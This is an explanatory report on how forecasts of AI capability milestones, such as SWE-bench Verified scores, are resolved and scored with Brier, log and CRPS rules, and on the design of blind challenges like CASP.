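# Scoring forecasts of AI capability milestones in open challenges

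## What it means to score a forecast of AI progress

A forecast of AI progress is a claim about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do by a stated date. To score one, someone waits until that date, finds out what happened, and measures how far the claim was from the outcome, using a rule the forecaster knew beforehand. Weather services have scored their own forecasts this way for decades. The practice is young in AI, partly because older forecasts contained little that could be measured. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues observed that earlier attempts mostly aimed at machine intelligence in general, for which no metric exists. They noted one exception, from 1995, when Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake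 Garry Kasparov in 1997.

The chess rating made that forecast checkable. Today, AI capability milestones serve the same purpose. A milestone is a stated level of performance, such as a test score or a competition result, that a forecaster predicts AI systems will reach by some date.

### One question, from wording to score

A simple example of a forecasting question is whether an AI system will score 80% on SWE-bench Verified by 31 December 2025. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. Its 500 tasks are programming problems from GitHub, a site where software projects keep their code and record bugs. Around the turn of 2025, AI Digest, a publisher of explainers about AI, asked the public to forecast the best score that any system would have reached by that date (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025).

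To score a forecast about a benchmark, someone has to decide whose report of the result counts. On *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, one trader pointed out that OpenAI reported its results on only 477 of the 500 problems. A system that solves 80% of those 477 could score anywhere from about 76% to 81% on the full set, so the missing problems alone could decide a question with an 80% threshold. Traders there also followed the benchmark's public leaderboard, where the top score rose to 62.2% in December 2024. OpenAI announced 71.7% for its model o3 the same month, so either figure could arguably count as the best performance to date.

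Question writers try to close such gaps with resolution criteria, the rules they write in advance for deciding the outcome. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, tells writers to define their terms, name an authoritative public source, and provide a fallback in case the source disappears. It also recommends a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a clairvoyant could say definitively if the criteria came true. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does poorly on this test because nobody has specified how to tell such a goal from one that humans supplied. A question about a benchmark score from a named source does much better. Precise criteria can still miss the event that forecasters care about. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of a question on whether North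 Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the criteria required confirmation by the US Department of Defense, which is a different event.

Forecasters then give a probability on a yes-or-no question; on AI Digest's question they gave a number and, if they wished, a range. According to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, 378 people answered, and their median forecast was 88%. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best known score from 55.0% to 71.7%, so later entrants had information that earlier ones lacked, and they were generally more bullish. This seems to have put early entrants at a disadvantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, finished 41st of 413 ranked entrants on the survey as a whole, but 8th among the 138 who had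 answered before the announcement, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

Organisers freeze forecasts because people who can revise them later have more information, so the date of the freeze matters. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* (2025) opened on 9 February 2025 and closed on 17 February, with resolution due on 1 January 2026. Its ten forecasters, whose median was 94.2%, could not revise their forecasts during the ten and a half months before resolution. Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024), which concerned an earlier, related benchmark, stayed open from 24 March to 31 December 2024. Its 25 forecasters ended with a median of 30.9% against an outcome of 29.38%. Their forecast looks far more accurate partly because they could revise it after seeing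 most of the year's results. In a blind challenge, the kind of contest most relevant to what follows, participants submit their forecasts and the organisers freeze them before any participant can know the outcome.

Resolution means deciding what the outcome was. At Metaculus, only administrators may resolve questions, and they liken the criteria to a legal contract, in which the written text governs even when it fits the spirit of the question badly. AI Digest's question resolved at 80.9%. The yes-or-no version with a threshold of 80% would have resolved Yes by four or five problems out of 500, but with a threshold of 85%, it would have resolved No.

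Some questions never get an answer. AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigned to its models for persuasion from medium to high, and the median forecast was 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, so nobody could be scored on the question. Metaculus leaves such questions out of forecasters' records. It labels a question Ambiguous when the facts are too unclear to decide, and Annulled when the facts are clear but events have overturned an assumption behind the question.

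The survey's median forecast of 88% missed by 7.1 percentage points. That error is hard to interpret without a reference forecast, a simple rule that a forecaster has to beat to show skill. Predicting no change after o3 would have missed by 9.2 points, so the survey's median beat that rule by about two points. The Metaculus median of 94.2% missed by 13.3 points, which was worse than predicting no change. The choice of reference matters, because predicting no change from the pre-o3 level of 55.0% would have missed by almost 26 points. For probabilities, scorers use formulas such as the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

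One result is very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Jonas Vollmer, also of the AI Futures Project, came 10th of the 413 even though SWE-bench Verified was his worst question relative to the others.

### Whose score it is

The example contains two scores that readers of AI news can easily confuse. The 80.9% is an AI system's score on a benchmark of programming tasks, which involves no forecasting. The 7.1 points are the error of the people who tried to predict that score.

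Scoring forecasts of AI progress can also be confused with scoring forecasts made by AI systems. *AI World Cup 2026* (2026) describes a contest in which language models and consumer assistants each submitted one complete prediction of the football World Cup before the tournament began, and earned points for exact scores, match outcomes, group rankings and the path through the knockout rounds. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports Brier scores for an AI system on yes-or-no questions about macroeconomics, politics, technology and sport. These scores measure how well a forecaster, human or machine, anticipates events in the world. If an AI system predicted every match correctly, that would show something about its own ability, but not whether anyone had predicted that ability.

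Scoring a forecast of AI progress means checking a prediction about what AI systems will be able to do against what happened. The prediction may come from a contest entry, a survey answer or a published essay. For instance, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* checks the scenario *AI 2027*, which predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025; the best actual score by then was 74.5%. Forecasts about AI can overlap with forecasts made by AI. *AIA Forecaster* includes a question on whether people would widely attribute a billion-dollar infrastructure disaster to an AI cyberattack, and an AI system could enter a contest on AI progress. A forecast is classified by what its question is about, regardless of who answers it.

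Six measures supply most of the outcomes in such questions:

- MATH is a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions.
- MMLU tests expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects with multiple-choice questions.
- SWE-bench Verified, as above, consists of 500 real software faults in the programming language Python, which human annotators checked before they went into the set.
- FrontierMath contains several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can verify.
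- ARC-AGI is a series of tests built on unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, which its designer François Chollet meant to resist memorisation.
- The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

### Why nearer milestones stand in for AGI

People mostly want these forecasts to inform decisions that extend beyond benchmarks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had in mind decision-makers in governments and major organisations, along with researchers in AI safety and governance who must choose what to work on first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) adds laboratories setting research priorities, funders directing grants and companies planning for changes in their workforce. (Language models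 wrote most of the first draft of this report for the research organisation RAND, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) A government that expects AI systems to handle weeks-long engineering projects within two years needs to prepare differently from one that expects this in twenty.

Much of that demand is for a date for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Sarma and colleagues define roughly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Many such dates have been forecast, but nobody can score them. AGI is a one-time event that had not happened when Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, so no forecaster had a track record on it. Even an announcement that AGI had arrived would not settle which forecasts were right, because definitions differ so widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines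 that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These milestones sound nearly the same to a casual reader, but a forecaster could be right about one decades before the other was resolved.

Forecasters are therefore scored on nearer milestones instead of AGI. A benchmark question usually has an outcome that most people accept within a year or two, so forecasters can begin to build a record. That record may not show how well they forecast AGI. Sarma and colleagues warn that a person may be well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time, and still be poorly calibrated on long-term, vague ones. Nobody has the data to check. This limits the use of the scores for the largest questions, but they can at least show who understood the pace of AI over the period already past.

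### The doubt, in two parts

Organisers have run scored challenges for years on predicting protein structures, earthquakes and influenza. Their method seems a natural one to borrow for forecasts of AI progress, but it may not work there. Whether it does depends on two separate questions, which could have different answers.

A forecaster's skill shows only over many separate trials, and AI milestones may provide fewer of them, because a milestone such as the first score above 80% on a benchmark happens only once. Adding forecasters does not help, since all 378 people who answered the SWE-bench Verified question were forecasting the same outcome. Adding benchmarks helps less than their number suggests. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in AI Digest's survey tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying capability. The announcement of o3 raised the best score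 on SWE-bench Verified by almost 17 points and the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. Someone who happened to expect one strong model would have looked prescient on both questions, which makes it hard to say whether they were right once or twice.

AI milestones may also be less physical than a protein's shape, which exists whether or not anyone holds a contest about it. A benchmark score depends on the test people built, how they run it and who marks the answers. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) lists what determines a score: the model, the benchmark and its version, how the model is prompted or equipped with tools, the computing budget for each answer, the judge and the date. The score can therefore change even when the model stays the same. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software around the models and the limits on how much text they could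 process, and their performance improved significantly, according to the change log in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

The results available for scoring a forecast also depend on what people choose to test and publish. Epoch AI points out that forecasters in the 2025 survey expected laboratories to tune their models for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that features in many product announcements, and to withhold results on a cybersecurity test for fear of scrutiny. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the survey's outcome of 1.13 came from runs of a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had evaluated them. In that case, the median forecast of 1.1, which looks almost exact, would have been too low.

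## How forecasts are turned into scores

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Much of the theory comes from meteorology, where forecasters make predictions every day and soon learn the results. Glenn Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) described a problem familiar to the US Weather Bureau, where he worked. Forecasters who know how they will be scored may resort to "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather. Brier wanted a rule under which forecasters would do best by reporting what they believed.

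### Three scoring rules

Brier's rule for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between forecast and outcome. If p is the stated probability, and o is 1 when the event happened and 0 when it did not, then:

Brier score = (p − o)²

For each question, organisers square the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the average of these squared errors over all the questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so scores in his paper run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as today's.

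The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

Log score = ln(p) if the event happened, ln(1 − p) if it did not

Higher logarithmic scores are better, and the best possible score is 0. In their review *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005, final version 2007), Gneiting and Raftery trace this rule back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

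Suppose Ana gives an AI milestone a 5% chance, Ben gives it 25%, and it happens. Ana's Brier score is 0.9025 and Ben's is 0.5625. Their log scores are about −3.00 and −1.39. Both did poorly, but Ben did better under both rules.

The rules differ in how much weight they give this one surprise relative to the rest of a record. Suppose Ana and Ben also answered nine other questions, and on each of them Ana gave 70% to what happened while Ben gave 60%. Over all ten questions, Ana wins on mean Brier score (0.171 against Ben's 0.200) but loses on mean log score (−0.621 against −0.598). She needs five of these ordinary questions to make up for the surprise under the Brier score and eleven under the log score. If she had given the milestone 0.1% instead of 5%, she would need 36 under the log score. If she had given it 0%, her log score would be minus infinity, and no number of ordinary questions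 could make up for it.

When an event happens, the Brier score hardly separates a 5% forecast from a 0.1% forecast (0.90 against 1.00). This matters if the forecasts are meant for someone preparing for a dangerous AI capability, who would act very differently on those two probabilities. Metaculus uses log scores partly because it wants to forecast consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%. But under log scoring, a single answer can decide a ranking. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calculates that a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong. The site limits such losses by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. Even so, a log-score ranking over a dozen AI questions may mostly show who avoided one extreme miss.

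Many AI questions ask for a number or a date instead of a yes or no. For these a forecaster can supply a whole probability distribution, and organisers can use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let F(y) be the probability she gives to a result of y or lower, and let x be the actual result. Then:

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

The term 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 when y is at least x, and 0 otherwise. Each value of y defines a yes-or-no question ("will the result be y or lower?"), and the integral adds up the Brier scores for all of them. Lower scores are better. Gneiting and Raftery note that the CRPS is in the same units as the quantity being forecast, and that it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number with no spread. AI Digest's question on SWE-bench Verified resolved at 80.9%, so a single forecast of 88% has a CRPS of 7.1 points. A forecaster who gave a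 bell curve centred on 88%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, would have scored about 4.6, because she had allowed some chance of a result near 81%.

For numerical forecasts, the log score is the logarithm of the probability density at the actual result. Probability placed near the result doesn't count. Many Metaculus users found this counterintuitive when the site surveyed them, but opinion was split and the site kept the rule. When the result can take only certain values, forecasters can also raise their scores by piling up density on exactly those values. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 prediction challenge where the log score rewarded this. The same trick would work for a single run on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which can only produce a multiple of 0.2 percentage points. Metaculus restricts how narrow a peak forecasters can draw.

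### Why honest forecasts do best

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. If every other report does worse, the rule is strictly proper. The proof for the Brier score takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q, and reports p. She expects to score (1 − p)² with probability q, and p² with probability 1 − q, so her expected score is:

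q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only (p − q)² depends on what she reports. It is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so she does best by reporting q.

The log score is strictly proper too, and so is the CRPS for any distribution with a finite mean. Some rules that look sensible are not strictly proper, such as Metaculus's example of a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the correct outcome. Under this rule, someone who believes that a fair die has a 17% chance of showing a six would expect a score of 0.72 if she said 17%, but 0.80 if she said 5%, and even more if she said 0%.

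### What the questions contribute to a score

The leftover term in the proof, q(1 − q), is the Brier score a forecaster expects even when she knows the true probability, q. If every event has a true probability of 30% and she forecasts 30% each time, she is perfectly calibrated but still expects a score of 0.21. If the true probability is 5% and she forecasts 5%, she expects 0.0475. A low average score alone therefore doesn't show whether the forecaster is good or the questions were easy.

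A contest that mixes near-even questions with questions about rare events can under-reward skill at predicting the rare ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) imagines 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who foresees every rare event but knows nothing about the coin tosses gets an overall Brier score of about 0.125, where lower is better. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses, scores about 0.10 and ranks higher. This matters for AI contests because the rare events may well be the ones that readers most want warning of. The paper recommends publishing the Brier score, the log score and calibration together, on the grounds that every common measure has some flaw.

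In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated the part of the Brier score that comes from the questions from the part that comes from the forecaster. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Sort N forecasts into groups by stated probability, so that group k contains nₖ forecasts of Pₖ, of which a fraction fₖ came true. Let f be the fraction of all events that happened. Then:

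Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − Pₖ)²

Resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)²

Uncertainty = f(1 − f)

Despite its name, reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, so higher is better. The term here does not refer to deciding a question's outcome. Uncertainty depends only on the events.

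In an invented example, a forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of 50 milestones, of which 30 happen, and 20% to each of another 50, of which 10 happen. Overall, 40% of the milestones happened, so uncertainty is 0.24. Her resolution is 0.04, since the two groups came true 60% and 20% of the time. Her reliability is 0.02, all from the group where she said 80% and should have said 60%. Her total score is 0.22, slightly better than the 0.24 she would have got by saying 40% every time. If she had corrected her overconfidence, she would have scored 0.20. Brier found similar overconfidence in 85 real forecasts of rain. When forecasters gave at least an 80% chance, it rained only half the time.

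Two forecasters with different strengths can also get nearly the same total score. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) simulated several forecasters to test the design of a contest among AI systems. Two of them scored 0.1945 and 0.1960. The one with the slightly better total was better at separating events that happened from those that didn't (resolution of 0.065 against 0.059) but had about twice the calibration error (0.011 against 0.005), so someone choosing an adviser might reasonably prefer either.

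Murphy's method needs many forecasts in each group. If every forecast has a different value, each group holds one event, so the fraction that came true is always 0 or 1. Resolution is then as high as possible, even for someone guessing at random. Analysts usually merge nearby probabilities into bins to avoid this, but ten AI questions spread over five bins would give almost no information about calibration.

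### Making scores comparable

Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. The oldest way around this is the skill score, which compares a forecaster with a reference forecast on the same questions:

Skill score = (forecaster's score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

For the Brier score, the skill score simplifies to 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by the reference score. A perfect forecaster gets 1, the reference gets 0, and anyone worse than the reference gets a negative number. In Brier's paper, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the skill score is about 0.55.

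A reference forecast has to use only information available when the forecasts were made, and a better reference lowers their measured skill. Siegert tested computer forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, which had an average CRPS of 0.138 degrees. The long-run distribution of temperatures scored 0.215, which gives the forecasts a skill of about 36%. But summers were getting warmer, and a simple rule that predicted each summer partly from the one before scored 0.179. Against that rule, the skill drops to about 23%. AI benchmark scores trend far more steeply than summer temperatures, so a reference that ignores the trend would make nearly every forecaster look more skilled than they are.

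Skill scores are also generally improper, even when the underlying rule is proper, because a forecaster can sometimes improve her expected skill score by reporting a probability that differs from her true belief. Murphy showed that for the Brier score the benefit of doing so becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, but a contest with ten questions is too small to rely on this result.

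Another remedy is to compare forecasters with each other. The peer score at Metaculus is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the same question. If Ana and Ben were the only entrants on their milestone, Ben would get about +161 and Ana about −161. The scores on any question add up to zero, and a question that surprises everybody doesn't lower anyone's score much. However, peer scores depend on how good the other entrants are, so a mediocre forecaster can get high scores against weak rivals, and a good one may get scores near zero against strong ones.

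Comparing people who answered different questions requires an estimate of how hard each question was. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) defines the difficulty-adjusted Brier score as the forecaster's Brier score minus the question's difficulty, plus the average difficulty of all questions. Where a prediction market has traded on the question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price. Suppose the market had given Ben's milestone a 10% chance. Its squared error is 0.81, so if the average difficulty is 0.15, Ben's 0.5625 becomes 0.5625 − 0.81 + 0.15, or about −0.10. Ben's forecast was poor, but his adjusted score is good because the market's forecast was much worse.

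This works only if the standard of comparison stays the same. If markets become more accurate, equally skilled forecasters who arrive later will look worse, because the market error they are compared with is smaller. Comparisons over time are also disputed on ForecastBench, a benchmark of AI forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Good Judgment, a company that sells the forecasts of superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments), objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that its forecasters answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while AI systems are now answering entirely different ones. Good Judgment has an interest in the result, but its description is fair, and the comparison depends entirely on the adjustment for question difficulty. *An IRT forecasting model* takes a more elaborate approach from educational testing.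 It uses item response theory to estimate each person's expertise and each event's difficulty at the same time, much as examiners compare pupils who sat overlapping papers.

Even comparable scores are hard to read. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, ask what anyone should make of a Brier score of 0.086, the superforecasters' result on ForecastBench. FRI now reports a Brier Index instead:

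Brier Index = (1 − √mean Brier score) × 100%

Perfect forecasts earn 100%, and constant forecasts of 50% earn 50%. The superforecasters' score of 0.086 becomes 70.6%, which is what a forecaster would earn by giving a 70.6% probability to everything that happens and 29.4% to everything that does not. It is not the percentage of questions the superforecasters got right.

Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that the index was strictly proper because it always ranks people in the same order as the Brier score. They published a correction after a reader pointed out that this does not follow. On a single question, the index reduces to 100 minus the absolute error in percentage points, so someone who believes an event is 80% likely expects to score 68 by forecasting 80% but 80 by forecasting 100%. This incentive to exaggerate weakens when the average covers many questions. Although the index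 and the Brier score give the same rankings, they can give different trends. When FRI extended a straight line to the date at which AI systems would match superforecasters, switching to the index moved the date from March to May 2027, with no change in the underlying forecasts.

### How many questions it takes

To find out whether Ana is really better than Ben, an analyst can subtract her Brier score from his on every question and average the differences. The average will bounce around because outcomes are partly chance. If d is the true average difference and s is the standard deviation of the difference on one question, the number of independent questions needed is roughly:

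n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). With invented values of 0.02 for d and 0.15 for s, the answer is about 440 questions, and halving d would quadruple that number.

| True difference in mean Brier score | Questions needed if s = 0.10 | Questions needed if s = 0.15 |
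|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 785 | about 1,770 |
| 0.02 | about 200 | about 440 |
| 0.05 | about 30 | about 70 |

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov arrive at 348 questions for the same difference and the same spread. They use 1.64 in place of 1.96 because they test only whether a forecaster is better than the market, not whether the two differ in either direction. They also show that the spread, which is the standard deviation of the difference between two people's scores, is 2|p₁ − p₂|√(q(1 − q)) when the two give probabilities p₁ and p₂ to an event of true probability q. For forecasts 15 percentage points apart on an event with a 50% chance, this is 0.15.

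*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) uses a similar bound to give a rule of thumb for 100 questions. Two people whose forecasts typically differ by 0.1 need a gap of more than 0.02 in their mean scores before luck becomes an implausible explanation. A forecaster whose true advantage was exactly 0.02 would exceed that gap only about half the time, and she would need about 200 questions to make luck an implausible explanation four times in five. Real margins are often smaller. The paper's author won a tournament by 0.002, and in the two tournaments that used the Brier score, first and third place were less than 0.01 apart.

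Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's simulation gave three forecasters better information than the market. After about 350 predictions each, their scores were better than the market's by 0.003 to 0.005, and none of the three leads was statistically significant. So a contest can easily fail to identify skilled forecasters. With twelve questions and a spread of 0.15, an analyst could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 0.12, half the gap between the scores for perfect foresight and for always saying 50%.

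The calculation also assumes that the analyst picked the two forecasters beforehand, whereas contests pick out the winner afterwards. Among 400 equally skilled people whose luck was independent, the top scorer would typically finish about three standard deviations above the average. When Metaculus first tried ranking its users by average peer score, it found that the leaders had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. All these figures also assume that the questions are independent, but AI milestones mostly are not, so the true requirements are higher.

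### Prizes for first place

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, but contestants usually want to win rather than get the best expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example with one event and two forecasters. One believes the event has an 80% chance and expects her rival to report 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 95%, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks is 80% likely. Exaggerating therefore quadruples her estimated chance of winning, even though it worsens her expected Brier score.

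Some contestants do choose their forecasts to improve their chance of a high rank. Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, runs an annual contest to predict US college basketball games. Andrew Landgraf, who built the winning entry in 2017, said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. A ranking can have this effect even without a cash prize. The Good Judgment Project, for example, rewarded rank by giving superforecaster status to the top 2% of its forecasters.

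Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks a single winner without using chance can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which better scores give better odds of winning. With two forecasters, each one's chance of winning is one half plus half the amount by which her Brier score beats her rival's. In the example above, the forecaster expects to win 50.5% of the time if she is honest and 49.4% if she exaggerates to 95%. The lottery rewards honesty, but it awards the prize almost at random. Under mild conditions, no other honest method does better with one event and two forecasters. With many events, organisers can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 100% as the number of events grows. This version requires that learning one outcome would not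 change anyone's beliefs about the others, a condition that AI milestones rarely meet.

Metaculus takes a less drastic approach and divides its prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total peer score. It calls this "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, and it gives less weight to questions highly correlated with others. Exaggeration does not necessarily make the crowd's forecast less accurate. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and others that, under one model of what forecasters know, a simple average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. They reply that better methods of combining forecasts outperform simple averages and can take advantage of honest reports. This debate about crowd accuracy is irrelevant to anyone using a contest to find good forecasters, because a bold entry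 near the top may reflect a strategy more than a belief.

### Choosing questions and choosing moments

Rankings also become distorted when entrants answer different questions. With raw Brier scores, entrants can improve their average by forecasting only events that are nearly certain. Scoring them against the crowd removes that incentive, but *Scoring Rules* notes that it encourages people to forecast only where they think they know more than everyone else. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the rule then used on two public sites, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, was not proper. It warns that platforms with such flawed incentives can fail to identify the best forecasters.

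To keep lucky newcomers from leading its rankings, Metaculus first tried requiring 30 answers. The leaders were then people who had answered between 30 and 40 questions, and changing the threshold only moved the cluster. Metaculus settled on adding imaginary questions with a score of zero to anyone's record until the total reaches 40, so a lucky streak of four questions is averaged with 36 zeros. In its tournaments, the site adds up peer scores instead of averaging them, and a skipped question counts as zero.

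Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole time a question is open, and counts the time before her first forecast as zero. In its example, someone joins a five-day question on the second day, moves from 40% to 70% to 80%, and averages +27 when the answer is yes. If she had entered only on the last day, at 80%, she would have averaged about +14. The rule encourages people to forecast early and keep updating, which suits a site that publishes live probabilities. But Metaculus acknowledges that someone with excellent judgment may score poorly just because she had no time to revise.

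Many questions about AI milestones can end early. Like a question about whether a person will land on the Moon before 2030, they can resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only at the end. If the average stopped when the question resolved, forecasters could benefit from starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later, since an early ending could only be a yes. The site therefore scores the remaining time as zero, so people who were right sometimes get surprisingly small scores.

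Analysts can also correct for timing after the fact. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the Brier score of the crowd's median when each forecast was made, so a late forecaster has to beat a crowd that has read the same news. It is simpler to score everyone on the forecast they held at one fixed time, but the window for entries then has to be short. Otherwise an announcement can give later entrants information that earlier ones lacked, as OpenAI's announcement of o3 did in AI Digest's survey.

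## Blind forecasting challenges in the natural sciences

The blind challenges on protein structures, earthquakes and influenza prevent entrants from knowing the outcome in different ways. CASP, the protein contest, relies on secrecy because the answers already exist in a laboratory or soon will. In the Californian earthquake experiments and FluSight, the influenza contest of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the outcomes have not happened yet. The same is true of AI milestones, but CASP has the longest record of the three challenges.

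### CASP and the hidden structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Biologists can determine the shape by experiment or try to compute it from the amino acid sequence. CASP, short for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested the computed shapes every two years since 1994.

Experimental laboratories supply the outcomes. Each round, experimenters tell the organisers about structures they expect to publish soon, and the organisers post the sequences for anyone to model. In the 2026 round, CASP17, automatic servers usually had 72 hours to return a structure, and teams with human experts usually had two weeks, according to CASP's *Questions and Answers*. The experimenters had to keep their results out of papers, preprints, conference material and the public Protein Data Bank until modelling ended. In return, CASP invites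 them to co-author papers in a special journal issue.

Independent assessors then compare the computed structures with the experimental ones. Under the CASP (2026) rules, they may not compete in the part of the contest they judge, and entrants may not contact them. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* adds that the assessors evaluate the entries blind.

Their main measure is GDT_TS, the Global Distance Test Total Score, which *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines as the average of four percentages. An analyst lays the computed structure over the experimental one and finds the percentage of a standard set of carbon atoms, one per amino acid, that lie within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their true positions. The analyst then repeats this for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. If the percentages are 60, 80, 96 and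 100, the score is 84 out of 100. This graded score gives more information about each target than a yes or no would.

The AI company DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, a deep-learning program, in CASP14 in 2020. CASP ranks groups by how many standard deviations they are above the average entry. On that measure, DeepMind scored more than twice as high as the runner-up, and up to three times as high on some classes of target. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median GDT_TS of the best models for each target that year was above 90.

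This result was convincing in large part because of the contest's design. DeepMind could not have trained its program on the answers, because nobody had published them. Easy targets don't explain the result either, since *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* points out that most CASP targets are harder than a newly solved structure picked at random. A lead that wide over dozens of targets is also unlikely to be luck, whereas the leads of a few thousandths of a Brier point that decide some forecasting tournaments could be.

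The leads have since become small. In 2024, at CASP16, 110 research groups submitted over 128,000 entries on 101 targets. For single proteins, an automatic server called Yang-Server ranked first, scoring slightly higher than AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's newer program. Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who organise CASP, found almost no improvement in the best scores since 2022. They think that for most proteins the models now agree with experiment about as closely as experimental error allows. The assessor for one experimental method used the computed models to suggest possible corrections to three of the experimental structures. When the experimental structures are no longer clearly more accurate than the entries, the contest can show that the field has reached a ceiling, but it provides little evidence about which group is best.

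The organisers also compare entrants with publicly available programs, including AlphaFold 3, on the same targets. In 2024, AlphaFold 3, run as a control, comfortably beat every participating group at modelling how small drug-like molecules bind to proteins, so without this comparison the winning group would have looked like the state of the art.

CASP has stayed useful partly by moving on to harder material. It added RNA in 2022. In the 2024 blind test, deep learning did no better on RNA than older methods, although some people had claimed that it had solved RNA structures too, and nearly all models were poor when no related structure was known. For 2026 the organisers looked for weaknesses, and suggested in their call for targets that a structure AlphaFold 3 can model well is probably not challenging enough for CASP.

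Choosing targets this way makes rounds hard to compare. If average scores fall, the methods may have got worse or the targets harder. Difficulty can also vary without deliberate selection. The assessor of protein complexes in 2024 thought that a slightly easier set might explain some of the apparent gain since 2022. Where possible, the organisers score each round by the previous round's criteria as well as the new ones, so that readers can see how much of a change in scores comes from the criteria. They cannot reuse the previous round's targets in the same way, because a target is no longer blind once its structure is public.

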